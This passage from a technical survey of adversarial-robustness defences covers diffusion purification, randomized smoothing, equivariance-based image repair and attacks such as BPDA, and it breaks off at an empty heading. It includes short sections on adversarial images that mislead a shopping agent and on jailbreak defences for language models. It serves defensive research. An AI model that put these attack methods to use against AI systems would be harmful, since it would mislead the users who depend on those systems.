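How robust a defence appears depends heavily on the quality of the attacker's gradients. When Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure using gradients computed as if purification left the image unchanged, the majority vote appeared to keep 72.27% accuracy, compared with 39.45% under exact gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this shortcut works on JPEG and blurring but not on diffusion models. JPEG and blurring barely change a clean image, so ignoring their effect is a fair approximation, whereas a diffusion purifier noticeably changes even clean images.

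MimicDiffusion is a more extreme case, generating a new image from pure noise and using the input only to guide the generation. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software omits by default. When Kassis and colleagues included them, robust accuracy fell to 2.73% if one misclassification among 128 purified images counted as a failure, and to 25.78% under a majority vote.

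They also built an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together, which makes the perturbation smooth and harder for random noise to drown out. It left at most 3.13% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.39% on ImageNet, even with voting. The attack limits the change in the image with a perceptual measure and can exceed the usual limit on each pixel, so these results show a weakness to another kind of change and don't replace the 39.45%. A purifier by Wesego and Rooshenas that optimises each input kept 90.10% accuracy in a small test of the same type of attack.

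### How much the secret randomness is worth

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested whether purifiers undo the attack. On CIFAR-10, attacked images were on average 1.08 away from the clean originals before purification and 3.64 away afterwards, and the purifier moved them mostly in directions set by its own random noise. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly found that purifiers usually smooth out the effect of a perturbation and rarely reverse it.

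Liu and Wei then isolated the effect of randomness by using the same random numbers during the attack and the test. Robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. They call the remaining robustness genuine and attribute it to compression. With the random numbers fixed, the purifier shrinks a small ball of images around the original to about a quarter of its radius, so fewer of those images cross the classifier's boundary.

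An attack averaged over the purifier's randomness is still weaker than one that uses fixed random numbers. On CIFAR-10, the averaged attack left accuracy at 59.3%. Liu and Wei attribute this to a mismatch: the averaged attack targets the purifier's typical behaviour, while the test uses one particular random draw. The averaged attack's direction had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best direction for that draw.

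*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports a similar drop but attributes the protection to the randomness. Its purifiers lost most of their robustness only when the attacker knew every random number in advance. A real attacker can't know numbers that the defender draws after receiving the image, so the 23.7% is too pessimistic for a single attempt.

Random transformations protect less well against attackers who can try again. If an attacked image has a 10% chance of fooling the defence each time, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) warns that testing one purification per image understates this risk. Secret randomness is therefore more useful where the defender can limit attempts, as in a login system that may block an account after a few failures. It is less useful against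 spam, because the sender can resubmit the same picture many times.

### Purification in front of an AI agent

The latest evaluation tests an online shopping agent, whereas earlier ones used small photographs. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text, choose a requested product from five on a web page. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255 per colour value, a visible change that leaves the product recognisable. The table shows the percentage of 60 pages on which the agent still chose correctly, and the accuracy lost on clean pages.

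| Defence | Loss on clean pages (points) | Attacker unaware of defence | Attacker aware of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion purifier | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Same purifier, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

Compression and simple noise lost most of their protective effect when the attacker knew about them. The purifiers did much better, but Lin and colleagues treat the purifiers' figures against informed attackers as upper limits, because the attack averaged over only two random draws at each step. The estimates for DiffPure fell a long way under better attacks, so the 80.8% may fall too.

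An attacker who doesn't know the exact defence can also prepare for a range of possible defences. In a test with smaller perturbations on photographs containing text, the agent used strong JPEG compression as a defence and kept 70.6% accuracy against attacks that accounted only for weaker compression. Its accuracy fell to 58.5% when Lin and colleagues added one attack that accounted for a wider range.

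Purification also has practical drawbacks that don't show up with small photographs. Diffusion models usually work at a fixed size, and shrinking the photographs to 256 by 256 pixels lowered the agent's score by 35.7 points on questions about the text in them. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced the loss to 4.0 points, but only with a vote over 20 purified copies. At 1.4 seconds per copy, making the copies one after another adds about 28 seconds per image.

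## Voting over noisy copies with a proven guarantee

Attacking a defence gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, so the estimates for diffusion purifiers kept falling as the attacks improved. Randomized smoothing gives a lower limit that no later attack can break. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how large a perturbation must be before it can change the vote.

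### How a vote certifies a radius

The method adds an independent random number to every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label. If p is above one half, the winner stays the same for every perturbation δ shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The length of δ is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to all the colour values. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius R is 1.16.

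This formula assumes that a single rival class gets all the remaining votes. If those votes are split among several rivals, the true radius is larger, but certifying it requires a second estimate.

Adding δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the winner 99% of the original cloud, the proof uses the one for which the winner loses the most votes after this move. This worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so only the noise in the direction of δ matters. To leave 99% of the copies on the winner's side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the image, which is a distance of 1.16.

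If δ has length d and points towards the boundary, the winner's share becomes Φ(2.33 − d/0.5), which is 91% for d = 0.5, 63% for d = 1 and 50% for d = 1.16. Any other classifier that starts at 99% keeps at least this share for a perturbation of length d, so a perturbation shorter than 1.16 can't change the winner.

A classifier with a flat boundary reaches the worst case, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. Smoothing such a classifier changes none of its predictions and only measures the distance to the boundary. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' one-dimensional example, where voting over noise gave back the original classifier.

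The proof requires no assumptions about the classifier, so it holds even if the classifier has the jumps that canonicalization creates. Smoothing removes these jumps because the vote shares change gradually with the image, at a rate limited by σ.

### Estimating the vote

For a neural network, p has no exact formula, so it has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winner, then 100,000 new ones to count its votes. From this count they calculate a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence and use it in place of p in the formula. In the example, the winner would need about 99.1% of the 100,000 votes to establish that p is at least 0.99. If the lower bound is one half or less, the method abstains.

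More copies bring diminishing returns. With σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Predicting a label without certifying a radius needs far fewer copies. Predicting from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the method abstained on 12% of the images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

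### Why adaptive attacks cannot break the guarantee

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the network's parameters, the noise level and the whole procedure, as long as the defender draws the noise after receiving the image. The proof covers every perturbation shorter than R, however the attacker finds it, so the guarantee does not depend on blocked or noisy gradients.

Repeating an attack also helps much less than it does against random transformations without a proof. Within the certified radius, a vote over a finite number of copies, set to 99.9% confidence, returns the wrong winner at most 0.1% of the time, so ten attempts succeed with a probability of at most 1%. However, an attacker can make the method abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie, which may be enough to disrupt a system that needs an answer.

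A certified label can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the method labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius.

The guarantee also covers only one kind of change, a perturbation of limited Euclidean length. A perturbation of length 1.16 could turn one colour value from 0 to 255, but spread equally over the roughly 150,000 values in an ImageNet photograph of the usual size, it changes each by less than one step on that scale. Spread equally over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each by about 5 steps. Covering the common limit of 8 steps per value on CIFAR-10 would take a radius of 1.74.

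A network from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) shows how much the measure of perturbation size matters. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 70.6% for perturbations of length up to 0.14, but attacks that changed each value by up to 8 steps reduced its accuracy to 21.0%. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

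### Making a finished classifier tolerate the noise

The theorem applies to any already trained classifier, but the certified radius is useful only if the classifier recognises very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, so accuracy falls.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply without noise training. Its method avoids both this training and the thousands of noisy runs by treating the network as nearly linear around each image and calculating an approximate distribution of votes. The method is up to 494 times faster on small devices, and the paper reports higher certified accuracy. But the statistical bound applies to the approximate distribution, and the real votes could differ if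 the network is far from linear, so the scores are not comparable with those based on real votes.

Another option is to put a denoiser in front of the trained classifier. The guarantee still holds because the proof treats the two as one classifier. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove the noise in a single step. This resembles DiffPure, but the vote over thousands of noisy copies provides a certificate.

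In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the denoiser's mistakes produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They searched for noise that leads to especially harmful mistakes and fine-tuned the classifier on the resulting images. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, at the best noise level for each radius.

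| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with noise, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 | 44–67 |
| Denoiser and finished classifier | 62 | 54 | 30 | 13 | 59–73 |
| Denoiser and fine-tuned classifier | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 | 67–76 |
| Same, fine-tuned on harmful noise | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 | 68–79 |

The second row is the most relevant for someone who can't retrain, and it is better than the 2019 result at every radius, partly because of larger networks. Hedayatnia and colleagues used only 100 test images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each, so the last row's lead over the third is six images at radius 0.5 and one at radius 2.0.

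On CIFAR-10, their method reached 69.6% at radius 0.25, 62.8% at 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0, with 75.2% accuracy on unmodified images.

Computation time remains a serious obstacle. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that randomized smoothing takes about three minutes per ImageNet image. The paper's own method is 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion-based methods. It reports higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and competitive results on ImageNet.

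Certification can be faster still for a network designed so that its output changes at most K times as fast as its input. If the sign of a score f(x) decides between two classes, no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/K can change the label. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, such networks provide a certificate in a single run. The certificate is deterministic, so it has no sampling error.

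These networks need a special design and training, so they are an alternative to inference-time methods. One of them is the CIFAR-10 network that lost most of its accuracy to 8-step attacks. It is 81.6% accurate on unmodified images, but its certified accuracy falls to 57.2% at radius 0.28. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to between 1 and 2 billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8 points over earlier networks of this type.

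### Certificates for brightness, blur and rotation

A small rotation or a change in lighting alters an image by far more than these radii cover. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) therefore randomize the transformation itself in *TSS*. To certify robustness to brightness changes, they add one random amount to all the pixels of each copy. If an attacker brightens the image by b, the total brightness changes are centred on b instead of 0. The same proof works in one dimension, and the radius is again σ Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.4, certifying changes of up to 0.4 requires Φ⁻¹(p) to be at least 1, so the winning class needs at least 84% of the votes.

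This works because two brightness changes in a row add up to one larger change. Blurs combine in a similar way, so the method can certify them too, even though a blur can't be undone and so blurs don't form a group. In practice, image files cut off values below black or above white, and the brightness certificate doesn't account for this.

Rotations don't combine exactly on a pixel grid. Turning an image by 15 degrees twice gives slightly different pixels from turning it once by 30, because software has to estimate colours that fall between the original pixels. Li and colleagues handle this interpolation error by returning to pixel noise:

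1. They rotate the image to many closely spaced angles within the range they want to certify.
2. They use votes over pixel noise to certify a radius around each rotated copy.
3. They calculate an upper limit on the distance from an image at any angle in the range to the nearest of these copies.
4. If all the copies get the same label and this limit is smaller than every certified radius, the label holds for the whole range.

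For the third step, they measure distances at a finer set of angles and bound how much the image can change between them. One CIFAR-10 setting used 556 angles and 200 finer points between each neighboring pair. This step doesn't run the classifier, so it took less than two seconds per image. They also black out everything outside a central circle, which avoids sudden changes at the corners.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The ordinary model scores 74.4% without an attack.

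| Change allowed | Smoothed, no attack | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% | 72.2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Strong blur | 59.2 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Rotation, up to 30 degrees | 46.2 | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling, up to 30% | 50.8 | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

The brightness certificate is excellent, and smoothing barely reduces clean accuracy. For rotation, the smoothed model loses 28 points of clean accuracy and does about as well under attack as the ordinary model. For scaling, it does much worse. The ordinary model is therefore the better choice for accuracy on rotated or scaled ImageNet photographs, unless a proof is essential.

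Results on CIFAR-10 were better. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, certified accuracy was 63.6%, while the ordinary model's accuracy under attack was 21.4%. Li and colleagues also certified combinations of transformations, since a real attacker may not perform a perfect rotation. For the same rotations combined with brightness changes of up to 20% and pixel perturbations of length up to 0.05, certified accuracy was 55.2%, compared with 0.4% for the ordinary model under attack.

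Certifying an ImageNet photograph took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds. The user also has to choose the transformations in advance. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) tries to avoid this restriction by certifying an ellipsoid around each input, aligned with the directions in which similar data vary.

### Certificates that follow a task's symmetry

When a task has an exact symmetry, an ordinary certificate for an invariant model extends to the whole orbit of each input it covers, meaning all of that input's transformed copies. Suppose a classifier of 3D point clouds is invariant to rotation, and a certificate guarantees its label for every cloud x′ within distance R of x. Every rotated copy gx′ gets the same label as x′, so the guarantee still holds if an attacker perturbs x by less than R and then rotates it by any angle, even if the rotation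 moves the cloud farther than R from x.

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) extends this argument to outputs that should transform with the input, such as the forces on a molecule. It compares f(x) with g⁻¹f(gx′). If the model is equivariant, the latter equals f(x′), so any bound on the difference between f(x) and f(x′) also holds after the transformation.

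For a graph, the relevant distance is the number of edges one must add or remove under the best renumbering of the nodes, which is NP-hard to compute. An equivariant model also avoids this computation, because a certificate for a fixed numbering already covers every renumbering.

This argument works only if smoothing preserves the symmetry. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction has the same distribution after a rotation, and a majority vote over labels doesn't depend on orientation. For predicted forces, taking the median of each coordinate separately gives a result that depends on the choice of axes, so Schuchardt and colleagues instead use the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy predictions, which rotates with the predictions.

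Group averaging can extend this argument to a trained model that lacks the symmetry. For quarter-turns of an image, one could average the classifier's outputs over all four turns, then smooth the average with independent noise on each pixel. The certificate would cover a small perturbation followed by any quarter-turn, but using 10,000 noisy copies would require 40,000 runs of the classifier. The argument doesn't increase the radius R for pixel changes alone.

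Schuchardt and colleagues tested invariance to the order of points on ModelNet40. Two smoothed classifiers kept more than 80% accuracy, though one had much better certificates than the other. For molecular forces, the certified changes in the predictions were 2 to 13 times smaller than the models' average errors. But the atoms were allowed to move at most 2 femtometres (0.00002 ångström), so these certificates cover only extremely small measurement or simulation errors.

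They also point out that image interpolation can break a model's equivariance, so the results suit graphs, molecules and point clouds better than photographs rotated by arbitrary angles.

### Voting over perturbed prompts

Similar defences for language models try to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give answers it was trained to refuse. SmoothLLM, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines in full, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in several copies of a prompt. It runs the model on each copy, takes a majority vote on whether the responses are jailbroken, and returns a response that agrees with the majority. The method deliberately damages the text in the hope of breaking the attack, unlike rewriting a question for accuracy, which preserves its meaning. Its guarantee is much weaker than the one for images because it assumes that the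 attack fails whenever at least k characters of the added attack text change. A string of seemingly random characters may be that fragile, but an attack in ordinary prose can survive many typos, and nobody can check the assumption for attacks they haven't seen. The number of changed characters is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence while a long paraphrase may leave its meaning intact. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate in place of the strict assumption. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adds a step that repairs the damaged prompts before the model answers.

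## Repairing an attacked image by restoring equivariance

Smoothing treats every image the same way and needs thousands of noisy copies to certify one. Mao and colleagues instead look for a sign of the attack in the image and try to remove it. When someone resizes or flips an ordinary photograph, a good segmenter's features mostly resize or flip with it. A perturbation tuned to one exact image may break this pattern. If it does, adjusting the pixels to restore the pattern could undo the attack without retraining the network or knowing the correct label.

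### How the repair works

The method uses a network's feature map F(x), a grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one part of the image. It repeats the first four of these steps, usually 20 times, before the last:

1. Transform the image in eight ways: four resizings to between 0.3 and 2 times the original size, two rotations of at most 15 degrees, a left-right flip and a change of colours.
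2. Run the network on each version and undo the transformation in the feature map, so that each cell returns to the part of the image it describes. A change of colours moves nothing, so there is nothing to undo.
3. Compare each of the eight maps with the map for the untransformed image.
4. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that brings the maps closer together, while keeping it within a fixed distance of its starting value.
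5. Run the network normally on the repaired image.

The score that the fourth step raises is

S(x) = Σ cos( g⁻¹F(gx), F(x) ),

where the sum runs over the eight transformations and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps match up to an overall scale. The procedure resembles the standard attack, except that the pixels move to increase agreement instead of error. Mao and colleagues usually let the repair move each value 1.5 to 2.5 times as far as the attacker may. They also add random noise to the early steps to keep the search from getting stuck, and the noise matters. In one test on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the score under attack was 24.5 with the noise and 16.7 without it.

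Some transformations help much more than others. With an ordinary segmenter on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the score under attack was 26.0 with resizing alone, 20.5 with flips, 17.0 with small rotations and 8.6 with rotations of 90 degrees or more. Segmenters are not equivariant to large rotations even on clean images, so disagreement after a quarter-turn tells us little about an attack. Quarter-turns are therefore nearly useless for this repair, even though they make group averaging exact.

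### Many constraints from one image

An invariance version of this defence would require features to stay the same after each transformation. Resizing or rotating an image moves its contents to other cells, so the feature maps don't line up. For this version, Mao and colleagues therefore averaged each map over all its positions and compared the averages.

That average discards the position of each value. Suppose a map has two cells with the values 1 and 0, and an attack makes a transformed copy give 0 and 1 after the transformation is undone. Both averages are 0.5, so the invariance score is perfect. The cell-by-cell comparison has a cosine similarity of 0, which gives the defence an error to correct. A map of 100 by 100 cells gives 10,000 such comparisons for each transformation, although they are far from independent because neighbouring cells cover overlapping parts of the image.

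A theorem in the same paper is meant to explain why more constraints help. It uses Fano's inequality, which limits how accurate any classifier can be with a given amount of information. With n equally likely classes and I bits of information about the label, the error rate e must satisfy

H(e) + e log₂(n − 1) ≥ log₂ n − I,

where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). For ten classes and 2 bits, the error rate is at least 19%, so accuracy can't exceed 81%. With 2.5 bits, the ceiling rises to 89%.

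The theorem assumes that the classes are equally common, that the classifier does better than chance, and that each restored constraint adds information about the label beyond the attacked image and the other constraints. Under these assumptions, each constraint raises the ceiling on accuracy. This doesn't establish that accuracy itself rises, because a classifier that is right 30% of the time is below both ceilings in the example and could stay at 30%.

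The last assumption is also hard to accept. The defence computes its repair from the attacked image, a fixed network and random numbers, and the last two add no information about the image's label. Strictly speaking, then, the repair doesn't raise the ceiling. It may still help, because an attacked network makes poor use of the information in the image and might do better with slightly different pixels, but this has to be tested. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues varied how many of the available comparisons they used, and robustness rose with the number.

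### Attacking through the repair

An attacker would like to use the gradient of the defended network's error with respect to the original pixels, but this gradient has to pass through all 20 steps of the repair. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that such a loop behaves like an extremely deep network, in which gradients tend to vanish or explode.

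Their remedy for unusable gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If h is the defence and f is the network, the defended prediction for an image x is f(h(x)). The attacker runs the whole defence forwards to get the repaired image h(x), but computes the gradient as if h had left the image unchanged. This means taking the gradient of the network's error at h(x) and applying it to x.

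Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, and a wrong class's score rises by 3 for each unit of the rounded value. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both round to 0.5, so the true gradient is zero and an ordinary attack stops. BPDA uses the slope of 3 instead and keeps increasing the value. Once it passes 0.55, the rounded value becomes 0.6 and the wrong class's score rises by 0.3.

The forward run has to include the real defence. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both directions made the attack many times weaker or useless, and that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong. Seven of the nine defences they examined, all accepted at a leading conference in 2018, relied on unusable gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

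BPDA works poorly on diffusion purifiers and, as Croce and colleagues warn, can be weak against long repair loops. A defence that survives BPDA may therefore still fail against an attack that uses a better approximation.

### How much accuracy the repair recovers

Mao and colleagues tested networks with and without adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. The ImageNet figures are percentage classification accuracy on a 2% sample of the data. The other figures are segmentation scores, which measure how much the predicted regions overlap the true ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 4/255.

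| Dataset and training | Clean, plain | Clean, repaired | Standard attack, plain | Standard attack, repaired | BPDA, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, adversarial | 51.5 | 49.3 | 26.5 | 32.2 | 30.4 |
| Cityscapes, adversarial | 53.2 | 48.7 | 26.6 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Cityscapes, ordinary | 58.3 | 38.0 | 1.3 | 30.8 | 11.6 |
| PASCAL VOC, ordinary | 69.5 | 56.6 | 6.5 | 43.5 | 25.7 |
| MS-COCO, ordinary | 63.0 | 44.7 | 2.6 | 24.5 | 18.7 |

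On the ordinary networks, the standard attack makes the defence look far better than it is. The Cityscapes score recovers from 1.3 to 30.8 if the attacker ignores the repair, but only to 11.6 if the attacker accounts for it using BPDA. The defence also lowers the score on clean street scenes by 20 points. Against BPDA, it therefore raises the overall score only if more than roughly two thirds of the incoming images are attacks.

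Adversarial training is a much better use of effort for anyone who can do it. The adversarially trained Cityscapes network has the same architecture as the ordinary one. Without repair, it scores 53.2 on clean images and 26.6 under the standard attack, and its lowest score under any attack in the paper is 23.5. The repaired ordinary network scores 38.0 and 11.6.

When added to adversarial training, the repair raises the score under BPDA by 3.9 points on ImageNet and 3.2 on Cityscapes. On Cityscapes, limiting the repair to 4/255 instead of 10/255 reduces this gain to 1.9 points, but it also reduces the loss in clean score from 4.5 points to 0.9.

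The invariance version did worse than the equivariance version under BPDA on every dataset. On the adversarially trained Cityscapes network, it scored 23.3, below the plain network's 26.6. This supports choosing equivariance over invariance, at least for segmentation.

On MS-COCO, the repair increased the time per image from 0.016 to 1.65 seconds, about a hundredfold, and memory use from 0.4 to 10.4 gigabytes. In another measurement in the paper, a run without the repair took 0.046 seconds, and the repair made it about 40 times slower.

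### Reasons to doubt the robust scores

BPDA ran for only 10 steps, each containing 20 repair steps, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps in their attacks. The repair also contains random noise, so a strong attack would average its gradients over several draws of the noise, as in expectation over transformation. More steps and better averaging could lower the figures in the last column.

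On Cityscapes, BPDA left the adversarially trained network with a score of 29.8, slightly above the 29.7 under the standard attack, which ignores the defence. Knowing about a defence can't make the best possible attack weaker, so BPDA probably fell short of the best attack here.

Another comparison suggests that symmetry accounts for only part of the gain on ImageNet. Adding random noise to the image raised accuracy from 26.5% to 28.0% under both the standard attack and BPDA. Almost any disturbance, including a random transformation, may slightly weaken the attack's perturbation, and this could explain some of the 3.9 points gained from the repair.

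Knowing the defence helps an attacker much more than Mao and colleagues' own test suggested. They tried an attack that raises the network's error and the agreement score together, two goals they argued conflict. On the ordinary Cityscapes network, the best attack of this kind lowered the repaired score only from 30.8 to 30.3, but BPDA lowered it to 11.6 within the same size limit. The first attack had little effect because its method was poor, not because the two goals really conflict.

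### Whether attacks break equivariance at all

The defence assumes that an attack damages equivariance and that the repair restores it. The paper's measurements of the agreement score support this on three of four datasets.

| Dataset | Clean images | Attacked images | Repaired images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| Cityscapes | 0.694 | 0.448 | 0.713 |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.900 | 0.642 | 0.921 |
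| MS-COCO | 0.901 | 0.774 | 0.914 |

On ImageNet, the attack hardly changes the score, so there is almost no damage to repair, yet the repair raises robust accuracy. It must work in some other way there, perhaps by disturbing the perturbation or by moving the image towards features that the network handles better. Adversarial training may also have made the ImageNet network's features so stable that an attack no longer shows up in them.

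Repaired images score higher than clean ones on every dataset. The search continues past the level of agreement that natural images have, which may be one reason it harms clean images.

To limit this harm, Mao and colleagues suggest measuring the agreement score first and repairing only images with a low score. On the ordinary Cityscapes network, this raised the clean score from 38.0 to 51.1, compared with 58.3 without repair. Checking an image took 0.17 seconds, about a tenth of the time a repair takes. They report little loss of robustness, but an attacker who knows the threshold can aim to stay above it, and the attack that preserves agreement is designed to do that. An image that passes the check goes to the undefended network, which scores 1.3 under attack. On ImageNet, the average agreement scores of clean and attacked images are so close that the check would hardly separate them.

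The check looks more useful for detecting accidental corruption than attacks. A further experiment used the variation between a network's outputs on transformed copies of an image to detect 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. It measured the probability that a corrupted image shows more variation than a clean one, where 50% is chance. This was 98% for every corruption on MS-COCO and between 77% and 100% on Cityscapes. On PASCAL VOC it ranged from 60% for changes in brightness to 98% for noise. Nobody designs these corruptions to evade the check, so the figures don't depend on the strength of an attack.

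### The earlier contrastive defence

The equivariance method grew out of a similar defence in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021). That defence makes copies of images by cropping them and changing their colours at random. It then repairs the attacked image using a contrastive loss, which is low when copies of the same image have similar features and copies of different images have dissimilar ones. A small extra network, trained in advance on clean images, computes these features.

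Attacks on the classifier also raised the contrastive loss, even though they didn't target it. The defence takes 40 gradient steps to lower this loss, and can change each pixel value by up to twice the attacker's limit. On CIFAR-10, with an attack limit of 8/255, the defence raised the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained network from 60.2% to 67.8% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Under another strong attack, it rose less, from 60.9% to 63.8%.

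Mao, Chiquier and colleagues also considered an attacker who tries to keep the contrastive loss low. They varied the weight on this second goal from 0 to 10, and the attack did the most damage at a weight of 0, which is the ordinary attack. They concluded that the attacker gains nothing by accounting for the defence, and used ordinary attacks on the plain network for their main results.

Croce and colleagues instead take this result as a sign that the attack designed for the defence was weak, since such an attack should be stronger than one that ignores the defence. They also explain why AutoAttack, normally one of the strongest tests, made the defence look most robust. When AutoAttack fails to fool the plain network, its software returns the original image. The plain network was already robust, so most of the images sent to the defence were clean.

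### An audit of nine defences

Croce and colleagues tested nine defences, including the contrastive one. All nine run an iterative procedure on each test input before or during the prediction. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The attacks were limited to 8/255, except in the second row, where the limit was 2/255. The last column shows the accuracy of the static model, without the defence.

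| What the defence does | Computing time | Earlier estimate | Audit | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 2× | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Corrects internal activations | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Raises the error for all classes together | 46× | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Makes two altered copies agree | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
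| Makes the image look clean to a network trained jointly with the classifier | 4× | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Makes the image look clean to a separate detector of attacks | 40× | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Lowers the contrastive loss | 407× | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

None of the five defences that started from a robust static model improved on it, and four made it worse. The other four defences started from models with little or no robustness and improved on them, but none came close to a good adversarially trained network. The generative model's 33.7% accuracy is a real gain over zero, but it takes 176 times the computation, and ordinary adversarial training easily exceeds it.

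The defence that raises confidence in the predicted class doesn't change the prediction, so it can't increase robustness. But it makes the error nearly flat around each image, which misleads attacks that use gradients or scores, so these attacks overestimate robustness. An attack that uses only the final label gave an estimate of 66.6% both with and without the defence.

The defence in the fifth row is the most similar to Mao and colleagues' invariance version, because it alters the image until the classifier gives two augmented copies similar outputs. The repair produces a series of intermediate images, and Croce and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradients over all of them instead of using only the last. With 1,000 steps, this attack reduced accuracy to 3.7%. The same method applies directly to the equivariance defence, which also produces a series of intermediate images, and could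 be much stronger than the 10 steps of BPDA.

### The dispute over batch size

The audit came before the equivariance defence and doesn't cover it. In their reply, Mao and colleagues defend only the contrastive method. They object that Croce and colleagues used batches of 50 images, because the contrastive loss compares an image with others in the same batch. They report that with their original batch size of 400, the contrastive defence still raises ImageNet accuracy from 26.5% to 28.8% under BPDA.

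Croce and colleagues, who give the original batch size as 512, used batches of 50 so that the test would fit on one graphics card. They acknowledge that the smaller batch may weaken the defence. But attacks prepared on the plain network gave accuracies of 67.0% and 63.9%, close to the published 67.8% and 63.8%, so the smaller batch doesn't seem to have weakened the defence against those attacks. Accuracy dropped to 58.4% only when they attacked the full defence with BPDA, averaging over 16 random draws.

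The released code takes the comparison images from the attacked batch, which could give the attacker an unfair advantage. Croce and colleagues therefore wrote a version that kept these images hidden from the attacker. This version didn't improve on the plain network, even against attacks prepared on that network.

The reply doesn't settle the matter because, besides the batch size, it changes the dataset, lowers the limit on the perturbation and apparently uses a weaker attack. A direct test would repeat the CIFAR-10 audit with batches of 400 and the same attack. The objection doesn't apply to the equivariance method, which compares an image only with copies of itself.

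### Later defences and the missing test

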